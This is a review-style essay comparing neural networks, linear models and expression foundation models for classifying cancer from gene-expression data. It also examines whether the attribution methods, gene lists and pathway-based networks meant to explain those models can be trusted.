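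At their best, SGD and liblinear performed about equally well. SGD was ahead for 58 of the 84 genes, but the differences centred on zero. SGD matched liblinear only after Crawford and colleagues had searched for a good learning rate, and it did worse with the library's default schedule. Sensitivity to the learning rate is thus a property of gradient descent, so replacing a network with a linear model trained the same way does not remove it.

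Other classifiers also differ in how much their performance depends on their settings. Piccolo, Mecham and colleagues (2022), in *The ability to classify patients based on gene-expression data varies by algorithm*, ran 52 classification programs on 50 datasets, most of them microarray studies of cancer. The coefficient of variation of the AUC across settings (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.01 for logistic regression and 0.22, 0.08 or 0.06 for support vector machines, depending on the software package. Two of those packages run the same underlying code, but only one rescales the genes by default. On one dataset, used to predict drug response, one of these two packages ranked second among all the programs and the other ranked last.

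### Hard to tune or unstable once trained

A network that is hard to tune can still be reliable once trained. A bad learning rate shows up as poor accuracy on held-out samples, and the researcher can discard that network, losing some computing time. The weights are fixed once training ends, so the network always gives the same expression profile the same label.

Sensitivity to settings is a bigger problem when researchers compare methods. A group that tunes its own network for weeks but leaves the rival methods at their default settings will probably find that its network performs best. In Piccolo and colleagues' study, the default settings were not the best for any of the four strongest programs, and were the worst for two of them.

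A finished model is unstable if small changes in the samples alter its labels, or if training it again produces a model that labels patients differently. One experiment by Hanczar and colleagues bears on retraining. They trained ten networks on patient samples only and ten on cell lines only, then tested each on both:

| Trained on | Accuracy on patients | Accuracy on cell lines |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 94.80% ± 0.42 | 59.29% ± 7.25 |
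| Cell lines | 66.33% ± 3.17 | 99.36% ± 0.12 |

The networks trained on patients performed almost identically on other patients, but their accuracy on cell lines varied widely. Tests on patients alone would have given little basis for choosing the network that worked best on cell lines. Hanczar and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a linear model, so it is unclear whether networks are worse than linear models in this respect.

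### Networks against simpler classifiers

Hanczar and colleagues compared their best networks with five other classifiers. Three of these were LASSO, a random forest and a linear support vector machine. Another was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw a curved boundary between the classes. The last was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. All were tested on samples that had played no part in the tuning:

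| Classifier | Cancer or not, microarray | Cancer or not, TCGA | Cancer type, TCGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 96.18% | 99.09% | 98.89% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian | 94.75% | 98.66% | 98.51% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 93.81% | 98.45% | 98.70% |
| LASSO | 93.79% | 97.70% | 98.46% |
| Random forest | 93.76% | 98.41% | 97.39% |
| XGBoost | 92.56% | 99.03% | 98.50% |

The network performed best on all three tasks, but on TCGA it beat the linear support vector machine by only 0.19 percentage points in classifying cancer type. Hanczar and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it amounts to about two of the 980 test tumours.

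On the microarray collection, the network made 27% fewer errors than the best of the other methods. One possible reason is that the collection mixes samples from patients and cell lines. The signs of cancer evidently differ between the two, since a network trained on one did badly on the other. A network can learn a separate rule for each, while a linear model has to use one set of weights for both. This can only be part of the explanation, because tree methods can also learn separate rules and did no better than the linear models. The collection also combines many experiments, and Hanczar and colleagues do not mention keeping all the samples from an experiment together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The network may therefore have made fewer errors partly by recognising experiments in which most samples were cancers.

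The comparison also favoured the network because it was tuned more. Hanczar and colleagues chose the network's settings as the best of more than 10,000 random draws. They chose the other methods' settings by ten-fold cross-validation on the training samples, and gave those methods only the genes that differed most between classes when tested one at a time. More tuning might not have helped the linear methods much, since Piccolo and colleagues found that logistic regression's results changed little with its settings.

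The networks did worse than the other methods with fewer than about 300 training samples, about equally well with 300 to 3,000, and better with more than 3,000, by a margin that grew with the number of samples. In the tasks limited to a single tissue, most of which had between 500 and 1,000 training samples, no method was significantly better than the rest. TCGA as a whole is large enough to favour a network, but a classifier for the subtypes of one cancer has far fewer samples to learn from. Even breast cancer, the largest group in Hanczar and colleagues' TCGA data, has only 1,101 tumours.

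Piccolo and colleagues found similar results on smaller datasets. They predicted 143 labels, including diagnosis, tumour stage, molecular markers and survival. With default settings, logistic regression had the best average rank by AUC and a simple neural network came second. Neither did well on every label, with logistic regression falling in the bottom quarter of programs for seven labels and the network for four. The network ranked lower in later rounds, when the researchers added clinical data, tuned the settings or selected genes. Another deep learning program was mediocre throughout.

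The ranking also depended on the measure. A classifier that always predicts the largest class came 18th out of 52 by accuracy. One linear method came third by the Matthews correlation coefficient (which uses all four cells of a two-class confusion matrix) but 28th by AUC.

Sometimes the best simple model did not use gene expression. For desmoid tumours, which grow in connective tissue, Piccolo and colleagues predicted how long patients would go without the disease progressing. When they replaced the expression profile with the patient's age, sex and tumour location, the AUC rose by 0.42.

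### What equal scores mean

If a linear support vector machine classifies 98.7% of tumours correctly by cancer type, a weighted sum of gene expression levels is enough to tell nearly all of them apart. A neural network's high score on the same task is therefore not evidence that it has found complicated interactions between genes. Switching to a linear model does not fix flaws in the data either, because a linear model can also use differences between hospitals if they help to identify the cancer type.

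However, the TCGA task was too easy to reveal much of a difference between the models, so the near-tie does not show that networks have nothing to offer. Hanczar and colleagues kept only cancers with at least 350 samples, which excluded rectal cancer, one of the hardest types to identify. The linear model made about 13 errors on the 980 test tumours. If a better classifier had corrected four of them and made no new ones, it would have cut the errors by almost a third. Even then, luck could not be ruled out, because four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight.

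Two equally accurate classifiers are also not necessarily interchangeable, because they can misclassify different patients, rely on different genes or differ in calibration. They can perform differently on other kinds of data too, as did the ten networks that agreed on patients but diverged on cell lines.

When two methods are equally accurate, the simpler one has practical advantages. Logistic regression took a median of 5.3 seconds in Piccolo and colleagues' tests, and it has fewer settings that a user could choose badly. Chowdhury and Kamal, who also trained a multilayer perceptron, used logistic regression to check how robust their results were.

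### Transfer from one dataset to another

Networks do best with thousands of samples, but most studies have a few hundred, so researchers often train a network on a large dataset and then adapt it to a small one. Hanczar and colleagues trained a network on all the cell lines in the training set, then continued training it on a small number of patient samples, a step called fine-tuning. With 25 patient samples, the fine-tuned network reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for a network trained from scratch. In the opposite direction, from patients to cell lines, fine-tuning gave 80.7% accuracy, compared with 55.6% from scratch.

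The benefit of pretraining disappeared at about 200 samples for patient data and about 400 for cell lines. It was greatest when fine-tuning could change every layer. When Hanczar and colleagues froze at least the first two layers, the network often did worse than one trained from scratch. The early layers had apparently learned features that did not suit the new samples, and the later layers could not make up for this.

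They also trained networks to recognise cancer in all tissues except one, then fine-tuned them on the remaining tissue. With small samples, this helped for about half of the tissues, including breast, liver and ovary in the microarray data. It made little difference for kidney, brain and colon, and lowered accuracy for skin and bone marrow. Transfer from a single cancer to another rarely helped.

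All of these experiments used labelled data for the first round of training. Unlabelled profiles are much easier to obtain, and a network can learn from them as an autoencoder, which compresses each profile into a short list of numbers and tries to reconstruct the original. Hanczar and colleagues trained the layers of their networks this way on 10,000 microarray or 3,000 TCGA profiles before fine-tuning. This step never improved accuracy, and for some cancers it lowered accuracy when labelled samples were scarce.

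Earlier papers had reported gains from pretraining, but Hanczar and colleagues point out that most of them did not compare against the same network without it. They also found that pretraining could help a badly tuned network, so in some of the earlier papers it may only have made up for poor settings.

Smith, Walsh and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction*, using about 37,000 unlabelled samples. They reduced each profile to 512 numbers with one of two kinds of autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of gene levels that vary most between samples. They used these numbers to predict labels in 24 classification tasks, 18 of which concerned the stage or grade of a TCGA cancer. All three methods gave worse predictions than the gene levels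 themselves.

Smith and colleagues suggest that this happens because an autoencoder learns to reproduce whatever varies most between samples. A gene that differs slightly but consistently between early and late tumours can be an excellent predictor but contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction, so the compressed profile may leave it out.

To avoid this, they trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the profiles and predict the known labels at the same time. This slightly improved predictions for held-out samples from the datasets that had supplied the labels, but did not help with new datasets. They recommend logistic regression with an L2 penalty, applied to the logarithms of the gene levels after subtracting each sample's mean logarithm.

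Gross, Dauvin and colleagues, in *Robust Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Representation Methods*, found that how well deep learning compared with simpler methods depended on the task. They repeated their comparisons on ten random splits and called a method better only if it won at least 75% of the time. Simple methods did as well as deep ones or better at predicting how long TCGA patients survived, but deep methods did best at predicting which genes a cancer cell line needs to survive. The amount of data may be one reason. The cell-line task paired 893 cell lines with 1,223 genes, which gives about a million examples, whereas the survival task had at most 10,736 patients.

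### Foundation models

Since about 2023, several groups have scaled up this idea into foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very many expression profiles. Many of them learn by predicting hidden gene values from the rest of the profile. Most of the early ones used single-cell data, in which each cell is measured separately. *A large-scale foundation model for bulk transcriptomes* (2025) argues that these single-cell models are a poor fit for tumour samples, because a single-cell measurement typically detects about 3,000 genes, while a bulk sample, which pools many cells, detects about 16,000. It introduces BulkFormer, a model with 150 million parameters trained on bulk profiles. *BulkRNABert*, by Gélard, Richard and Pierrot, presents a smaller model of the same kind and reports a significant improvement over earlier methods in classifying TCGA cancer types.

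Bohl, Theus and colleagues (2026), in *GeneICL*, compared several of these models with ordinary classifiers. Their benchmark has 27 classification tasks with a median of 144 samples, and most of the tasks concern the response to a treatment or the return of a disease. These are some of the average results:

| Model | Pretraining | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneICL | Artificial tasks on simulated profiles | 0.741 | 0.588 |
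| Elastic net (linear) | None | 0.735 | 0.621 |
| TabFM | Tables of many kinds | 0.721 | 0.577 |
| Random forest | None | 0.690 | 0.510 |
| Multilayer perceptron | None | 0.684 | 0.566 |
| BulkFormer | Bulk profiles | 0.683 | 0.565 |
| BulkRNABert | Bulk profiles | 0.670 | 0.542 |
| scGPT | Single cells | 0.613 | 0.516 |

Bohl and colleagues compared five models from the expression literature with an elastic net, a linear model with L1 and L2 penalties. The elastic net beat all five on every measure. BulkFormer did no better than a multilayer perceptron that had no pretraining.

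GeneICL, Bohl and colleagues' own model, receives a study's labelled samples together with the new sample and predicts the new sample's label in one pass, without changing its weights. They pretrained it on artificial tasks with simulated expression profiles and randomly generated labels. Its AUC was 0.006 higher than that of the elastic net, but its balanced accuracy was lower. The realistic profiles contributed little to the classification results. The same model had an AUC of 0.737 when they pretrained it on generic artificial tables instead.

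In their benchmark, Bohl and colleagues tuned the ordinary classifiers separately for each task but ran the foundation models with fixed settings, which probably favoured the elastic net over BulkFormer. They also dropped candidate tasks that TabPFN-3, a general-purpose model for tables, could not predict, which may have favoured models that work similarly, including GeneICL. None of the tasks was to name a cancer type from tumour tissue, so the results do not directly contradict those of Gélard and colleagues. They do show that the clinical questions are much harder, with a best balanced accuracy of 62%, compared with about 94% for naming 33 cancer types on TCGA.

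Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, found a similar result in single-cell data. Careful normalisation and linear methods matched or nearly matched the best published results on several standard tests, and did better than the foundation models on cell types and species missing from the training data.

Some recent comparisons include no simple model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Benchmarking gene expression foundation models on bulk RNA-Seq data*, tested seven foundation models on TCGA. Two models trained on single-cell data, CellFM and scFoundation, predicted mutations better than BulkFormer, with AUCs of 0.870 and 0.858 against 0.827. But Kim and Lee did not make the same predictions from gene expression levels alone, so we can't tell whether any of the seven models added information. Their survival results are hard to use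 because they call scores of 0.672 and 0.839 comparable.

A foundation model can also be less accurate than older networks at identifying cancer types. *Self-Supervised Contextual Representation Learning for Transcriptomic Generative AI* (2026) reports 90.8% accuracy on the 33 TCGA types, while Mostavi and colleagues' small convolutional networks reached about 95% on different test samples. The foundation model's average AUC is 0.997, which is compatible with 90.8% accuracy because the AUC for each cancer type compares that type with all the others, most of which are easy to rule out.

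Pretraining on data from many laboratories might still help a classifier cope with samples from a new laboratory. This is the stated aim of *RNABag* (2026), a foundation model. Its training included artificially altered profiles to make it less sensitive to batch effects, which are differences caused by how samples were handled or measured. Bohl and colleagues' benchmark could not have detected this benefit, because the training and test samples in every task came from the same cohort.

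## Experiments on which genes a network uses

Two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different genes. A network that identifies prostate cancer by genes active in every prostate is more likely to work in another hospital than one that relies on genes whose readings depend on how a laboratory stored its samples. Many researchers hope that a network's most important genes will reveal how a cancer works. To find those genes, they calculate an attribution for each gene, a score for how much it contributed to the network's output, and list the highest-scoring genes.

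A list of the genes a network is thought to use can fail in three ways. The network may hardly use those genes. Training the same network again may produce a different list. Even a list that describes the network correctly every time may reveal little about cancer, because a gene can help to recognise a tumour without contributing to its cause.

### How attribution methods work

Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for one class. Saliency, the simplest method, measures how steeply that score changes with the level $x_g$ of gene $g$, $|\partial f/\partial x_g|$. It ignores how active the gene is in the sample. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the gene's level, $x_g\,\partial f/\partial x_g$, so an inactive gene scores zero.

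Both methods use the slope at a single point, which can mislead if the slope changes as gene levels rise. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a reference profile $x'$, the baseline, to the sample:

$$\text{IG}_g(x) = (x_g - x'_g)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_g}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores of all the genes add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs.

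Shapley values come from game theory. To calculate them, a program starts from the baseline, switches the genes one at a time to their levels in the sample, and records how much each switch changes the output. A gene's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching it, taken over every possible order of switching. An exact calculation for $G$ genes needs the output for $2^G$ profiles, so with thousands of genes the program has to estimate the values. Divate and colleagues' network, which Chowdhury and Kamal list among earlier classifiers, used 976 genes ranked by Shapley values.

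Layerwise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed it in proportion to what each contributed.

Suppose a network has two genes and one hidden unit, with $f = \max(0,\, 2x_A + x_B - 2)$. For a tumour with $x_A = 3$ and $x_B = 2$, the output is 6. With a baseline of zero for both genes, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Gene A | Gene B | Total |
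|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Layerwise relevance propagation | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Gradient times input gives a total larger than the output because it applies the final slope to the whole line from the baseline, although the slope is zero for the first quarter, where the unit's sum is still negative. Integrated gradients counts only the other three quarters, so gene A gets 3 × 2 × 0.75 = 4.5. Gene A's Shapley value is 5, the average of the 4 it adds to the output when switched before gene B and the 6 it adds when switched after.

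The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the choice of attribution method. If the baseline is normal tissue with gene A at 3 and gene B at zero, the output rises only from 4 to 6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then attribute the whole increase to gene B and none to gene A.

### Ten retrainings on five datasets

Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, put these gene lists through a series of tests. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost, multilayer perceptrons and graph networks on 60% of the samples in each of five datasets and tested them on the rest. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

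| Task | Samples | Logistic regression (L1) | Perceptron | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 cancer types | 9,853 | 95.0% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| Breast tumour or adjacent tissue | 1,210 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Five breast cancer subtypes (PAM50) | 916 | 92.3% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Breast tumour or healthy breast, with GTEx | 1,384 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Tumour or healthy, all tissues, with GTEx | 17,600 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

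They trained every model except XGBoost ten times on the same samples, changing only the random starting weights, and ranked the genes by integrated gradients. In all five datasets, two runs of logistic regression shared, on average, more than 92 of their top 100 genes. The lists from perceptrons and graph networks varied more. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best set of weights, which every run approaches, while different runs of a network can end with different weights.

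Lists from different methods had much less in common. The perceptron and logistic regression tended to give similar lists, but these differed a lot from those of DESeq2, a standard statistical test for genes whose activity differs between groups. A single logistic regression could also yield two different lists, one from its weights and one from integrated gradients. In a linear model, the integrated gradient is the weight times the gene's distance from the baseline. A gene with a large weight that barely differs between tumour and normal tissue therefore ranks high by weight but low by integrated gradient.

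For this reason, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* that nobody should call a model's explanations stable after checking only one attribution method. They write about computer vision, but the two lists from one logistic regression illustrate the same point.

Bontonou and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on selected genes only. For the breast task with GTEx samples, the perceptron, logistic regression and XGBoost performed as well with the ten top-ranked genes as with all 14,373, while the graph network needed 100. Classifying the subtypes required 500 genes. The top-ranked genes therefore seem to be the ones that matter.

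However, the 100 lowest-ranked genes were also enough to reach the best balanced accuracy on the same breast task. On the subtypes, the lowest-ranked genes did only slightly worse than the highest-ranked ones, and randomly chosen genes came in between. A perceptron also did better with genes chosen by DESeq2 than with the genes that ranked highest in its own attributions. Bontonou and colleagues suggest that the perceptron reached almost perfect accuracy so early in training that it never needed the most informative genes.

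The breast task is an extreme case, because about 90% of its genes differ significantly between tumour and healthy samples. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with cancer, because the tumours came from TCGA, while part of the healthy tissue came from GTEx, most of whose donors were deceased. One software pipeline processed all the data, but it can't undo differences in how the tissue was collected and stored.

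The graph network classified 99.4% of samples correctly on the task with all tissues, but its 100 top-ranked genes differed between tumour and healthy samples no more than randomly chosen genes did. Either the network used combinations of genes that a gene-by-gene test cannot detect, or integrated gradients did not find the genes it used. Bontonou and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the network's gene lists.

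### Why the lowest-ranked genes work

Genes act in groups. When a tumour grows quickly, for instance, many genes involved in cell division become more active together, so a classifier can get the same information from any of them.

Take the simplest case, in which two genes always have the same level $x$ and a linear model adds them up:

$$w_1x + w_2x = (w_1 + w_2)\,x$$

Only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. The loss has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount at each step and the difference between them stays constant. If the best sum is 1, starting weights of 0.3 and 0.1 end up at 0.6 and 0.4. Swapping the starting weights swaps the final weights, which gives a second model that makes identical predictions but ranks the genes in the opposite order.

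Adding an L2 penalty makes every run end at 0.5 and 0.5, because the penalty is lowest when the weights are equal. An L1 penalty is the same for every split between positive weights. With real genes, whose levels never match exactly, an L1 penalty tends to put most of the weight on the slightly better gene and set the other gene's weight to zero. That other gene then has an attribution of zero, although a model trained without the better gene would do almost as well.

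Weak signals also add up. Suppose the average level of each of $k$ genes differs between two equally common classes by $\delta$ standard deviations, and the genes vary independently within each class. A classifier that sums them has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.5$, one gene gives an accuracy of 60% and 100 genes give 99.4%. Real genes overlap, so more of them may be needed, but a hundred unimpressive genes can still separate two classes almost perfectly.

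Bontonou and colleagues observed this redundancy inside trained models by masking genes, replacing their levels with baseline values without retraining. On the breast task with GTEx, the perceptron's predictions held up when they masked all but its top 1,400 or so genes, and also when they masked only those genes.

### Plausible pathways from untrained networks

Researchers often defend a gene list by showing that it makes biological sense. They usually use an enrichment test to check whether the list contains more genes from a known pathway than expected by chance. For example, a random list of 100 genes out of 20,000 would contain about one gene from a 200-gene pathway on average, and five or more less than 1% of the time.

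Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020) applied this argument in *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction* to a network that separated cancer from non-cancer samples with 95.7% accuracy. They ranked the genes by layerwise relevance propagation and tested lists of 100 to 5,000 genes against a database of links between genes and diseases. For most list lengths, the p-value for "cancer" was around 0.05, much lower than for lists based on the network's weights. They concluded that agreement with known biology gives more confidence in the network's predictions. However, a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, and the comparison also assumes a network that had learned nothing would produce a list with no such agreement.

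To test that assumption, Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, trained a network with convolution and attention layers on all 60,660 genes in the TCGA files. It reached 93.1% accuracy over the 33 cancer types. Gradient times input picked out well-known markers, including the genes for the prostate protein PSA (KLK3), liver albumin (ALB) and a thyroid protein (TG). The gene lists it produced had 54 significant associations with published sets of genes that respond to particular interventions, compared with an average of 14.9 for random lists of equally active genes and none for saliency lists.

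Grundy also calculated attributions for networks that had never been trained, and these gene lists also had significant associations that matched the right tissues, which would usually count as success. So did lists of the most active genes in each cancer type, which don't involve a network. An untrained network's slopes are random, but gradient times input multiplies each slope by the gene's level. Albumin is so active in liver tissue that it can rank high with almost any slope.

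To test whether the trained network used the genes on its lists, Grundy replaced the ten top-ranked genes for each cancer type and measured how far the classification margin fell. The margin is measured in logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. With two classes, a margin of 5 means a probability above 99%.

| How Grundy ranked the genes | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
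| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Attributions of an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity in that cancer type | 17.1 |
| Saliency, trained network | Less than 1 |
| Random genes of similar activity | Less than 1 |

The trained network's attributions did best, so they contained information about the network that the controls lacked. However, the untrained network's list had about two thirds as much effect. High activity alone cannot explain this, because random genes of similar activity had little effect. Most very active genes are probably active in every tissue, while the top of each list contains the few that are very active in one tissue. Saliency did no better than random genes.

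Grundy also compared the marker genes from networks with different random starts, using the Jaccard index. For two lists $A$ and $B$, this is the number of genes on both divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten genes with four in common contain 16 different genes, so their Jaccard index is 4/16, or 0.25. Grundy's average index was 0.23 across random starts, so two lists of equal length typically shared a little over a third of their genes. Across different configurations of the network, the average was 0.20. This is far more overlap than chance would produce among 60,660 genes, but a researcher who published the markers from one training run would have published mostly different genes from another.

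Other experiments have found more stability. *Causal Integrated Gradients*, a 2026 paper on a new attribution method, measured how much each gene's percentile rank varied between training runs in an experiment with interferon beta, an immune signal. For integrated gradients, the typical standard deviation was about 0.1, where 0 would be perfect stability and 0.278 is the value expected by chance. The two results are compatible because a standard deviation of 0.1 is 1,500 places in a list of 15,000 genes, so the overall order can be fairly stable while many of the top genes change.

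Grundy concludes that the recovered gene sets mostly reflect tissue identity rather than processes specific to cancer. Healthy prostates make PSA, for example, and healthy livers make albumin. This fits with Mostavi and colleagues' network labelling normal kidney as kidney cancer. Tissue genes are sensible to use for identifying a tumour's origin, at least while the tumour still resembles its tissue of origin, but they are poor candidates for causes of cancer or drug targets.

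### Unstable signatures before deep learning

Unstable gene lists long predate these networks. In the early 2000s, many groups published prognostic signatures, which are lists of genes whose activity predicts how a patient's cancer will progress. *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) reanalysed the seven largest such studies, repeatedly drawing random sets of patients for training. The selected genes depended strongly on which patients were in the training set. In five of the seven studies, the signatures predicted outcomes no better than chance.

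Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, found that a single breast cancer dataset could yield many different gene lists that predicted survival about equally well. Many genes correlated with survival to nearly the same degree, and these correlations shifted with the choice of patients, so a small change in the data was enough to reorder the highest-ranked genes.

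Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random gene lists of the same length, and 28 of the 47 were not significantly better at predicting outcomes. Detours later wrote in *Confounded Cancer Markers* that "signatures made of random genes are prognostic as well". Cell division explains much of this. Fast-growing breast tumours tend to have worse outcomes, and the expression of so many genes varies with growth that a random list usually includes some of them.

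A signature can be useful for prognosis even if another list of genes would have done equally well. But Venet and colleagues' result undermines the inference that genes drive a disease because they predict survival. Bontonou and colleagues' experiment with the 100 lowest-ranked genes undermines the equivalent inference for classification. The older signatures also changed with the patients. Bontonou and colleagues kept the training samples fixed, so their figure of 92% for logistic regression does not measure how stable the list would be with different patients.

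### Networks wired from known pathways

Some groups try to avoid the problem by building biological knowledge into the network, so that each hidden unit stands for a named biological function. In *Deep GONet* (2021), Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues used six levels of the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological functions that runs from specific to general, as the network's six hidden layers. The first layer represents 1,574 specific functions and the last represents 90 general ones.

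Every unit can connect to every unit in the next layer, which gives 90.1 million connections. Only about 48,000 of these, or 0.05%, correspond to links in the ontology. During training, Bourgeais and colleagues penalised all the others by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha \sum_l \big\lVert W^{(l)} \otimes (1 - C^{(l)}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $C^{(l)}$ is 1 for a link in the ontology and 0 otherwise, and $\otimes$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The larger $\alpha$ is, the closer the network comes to the ontology. They didn't remove the other connections altogether, because a third of the probes on their microarrays have no annotation in the ontology and would then have had no route into the network.

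On 22,309 microarray samples, the ontology network that Bourgeais and colleagues chose to interpret separated cancer from non-cancer with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary perceptron and 94.8% for a linear support vector machine. They describe these results as similar, but the ontology network made about 50% more errors than the perceptron. On 11 TCGA cancer types, however, it scored 97.0%, between the perceptron's 96.2% and the support vector machine's 97.7%.

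At the largest $\alpha$, where almost only ontology links remained, the microarray network labelled every sample as cancer. Bourgeais and colleagues infer that accurate predictions require some links from outside the ontology. Alternatively, a network with so few links may have been hard to train. Beyond the first hidden layer, units have only one or two ontology links on average, but the initial weights were scaled for hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the signal may have faded before it reached the output.

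Naming a unit after a function does not make the unit represent it, and Bourgeais and colleagues deserve credit for checking. For each of the 1,574 functions in the first layer, they set all other probes to zero and recorded which units responded:

- 850 units responded most strongly to the probes of their own function.
- For another 121, their own function ranked between second and 16th.
- 591 units responded to none of the sets, and these mostly mattered little for the predictions.
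- 12 units responded to other functions but not to their own, although they ranked among the 1,000 most important.

One of the 12 is named "negative regulation of chemokine (C-C motif) ligand 4 production". It was the 15th most important unit in the layer, although only two probes are annotated with its function. Of the 1,000 strongest connections from outside the ontology, 890 led to this unit, mostly from probes without any annotation. Training had made it a catch-all for genes that the ontology did not place elsewhere. A doctor who read its label in an explanation would conclude that chemokine production had influenced the diagnosis.

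A pathway network can also predict well for reasons unrelated to biology. Cutting most of the connections leaves fewer weights to fit, which may help by itself when samples are scarce. Researchers can test this by assigning genes to pathways at random while keeping the number of links the same. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) suspected that this sparsity, rather than the biology, explained the benefits reported for pathway networks. They reviewed the published models and compared those with public code against randomised versions, which performed about as well. This agrees with the earlier finding that shuffling the genes in a protein interaction graph made little difference to accuracy.

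Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the pathway scores in the original networks are meaningless. But a high score for a real pathway needs further support, because a randomised network also has a "most important pathway", whose genes have nothing in common. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) examined these scores in P-NET, a pathway network that uses mutations to tell metastatic from primary prostate cancer. The scores varied when they retrained the network, and partly reflected how the pathway database had connected the units.

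### Averaging, perturbation and sparse models

The simplest remedy for random starts is to train many networks and average their attributions. If a gene's percentile rank has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.03. With integrated gradients, the average of ten networks' attributions equals the attribution for their average output, because taking slopes and averaging are both linear operations. A hospital could therefore use the average output of all ten networks as its classifier and get a steadier explanation of that classifier. If it used only one of the networks, the averaged explanation would describe a typical network rather than the one in use.

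Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. If all ten networks learned from the same patients, the average list can still depend on those patients, as the prognostic signatures did. Averaging also does not remove the influence of gene activity. In untrained perceptrons, a ranking of genes by the average size of gradient times input over many random starts would approach a ranking by activity, and it would look stable.

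Perturbation is a better check than pathway enrichment on whether a gene list describes the network. In Grundy's experiment, it distinguished the attributions of trained networks from those of untrained ones, which pathway enrichment had not done. But a small effect doesn't show that the network ignored a gene, because masking one gene may change little if another carries the same information. Replacing gene levels can also create profiles that no tissue has, such as a liver tumour without albumin, and a network's output for such a profile may mean little.

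Perturbation results need controls as well. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) examined the effects of deleting one gene at a time from a single-cell model's input. Nuisance variables explained 93% to 96% of the variation in these effects in untrained models that averaged over all genes, and 27% to 49% in trained models. In simulated data, deletion detected real regulation with an AUC of 0.684, compared with 0.520 for a ranking by frequency, but the paper recommends adjusting for the nuisance variables first.

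Even a well-controlled computational perturbation can show only that a network relies on a gene, not what the gene does in a tumour. Finding that out requires changing the gene's activity in living cells, and Bontonou and colleagues likewise call for laboratory experiments on the gene sets their methods found.

The remaining option is a model that needs no separate explanation. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty had the best or joint-best balanced accuracy on four of Bontonou and colleagues' five tasks, and was 0.1 points behind the perceptron on the fifth. On the breast task with GTEx it used 206 genes, and about 70 were enough to preserve its predictions. Anyone can work out from its weights exactly how each gene contributed to a patient's score. Since the networks were no more accurate, there is little reason to prefer them if the aim is a readable classifier.

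A sparse model still reveals little about biology. It omits genes that duplicate the information in the ones it selects, and the number it selects depends on the strength of the penalty. Crawford and colleagues found that this number can also depend on the solver. With 33 cancer types, the model had about 13,600 non-zero weights, an average of about 400 per type, which is more than a doctor could reasonably check.

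### Whether explanations expose a faulty classifier

In their 2020 paper, Hanczar and colleagues say that explaining a network is useful in practice because doctors need to know that it isn't relying on an artefact of the data. An explanation could catch a crude fault, such as a network predicting prostate cancer partly by identifying men. A developer would see genes on the Y chromosome ranked as the most important for the prediction.

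Faults that come from a laboratory may be much harder to see. Decaying RNA slightly changes the readings of many genes, and a network can add up these small changes without any one gene standing out. Some genes follow sample quality closely enough that Chowdhury and Kamal filtered them out, but a doctor would have to recognise their names to spot them in a list. The list for a prostate tumour could still begin with KLK3 and look reasonable. Untrained networks also produce reasonable-looking lists, so a familiar gene at the top is only weak evidence that a network is reliable.

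Some evidence suggests that explanations can help developers. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used attributions to find possible shortcuts in models that identify cell types or predict the effects of interventions. The attributions also gave information about a prediction's reliability beyond the model's own output. The biological conclusions, however, depended on suitable baselines and matched controls. Hanczar and colleagues similarly noticed that their cancer network's errors tended to share the same patterns of important units. A program might use such patterns to flag doubtful predictions, but those errors came from the same data collection as the training samples.

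*Signal or noise?* (2026), a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, recommends using attributions cautiously and only with checks designed for the task.

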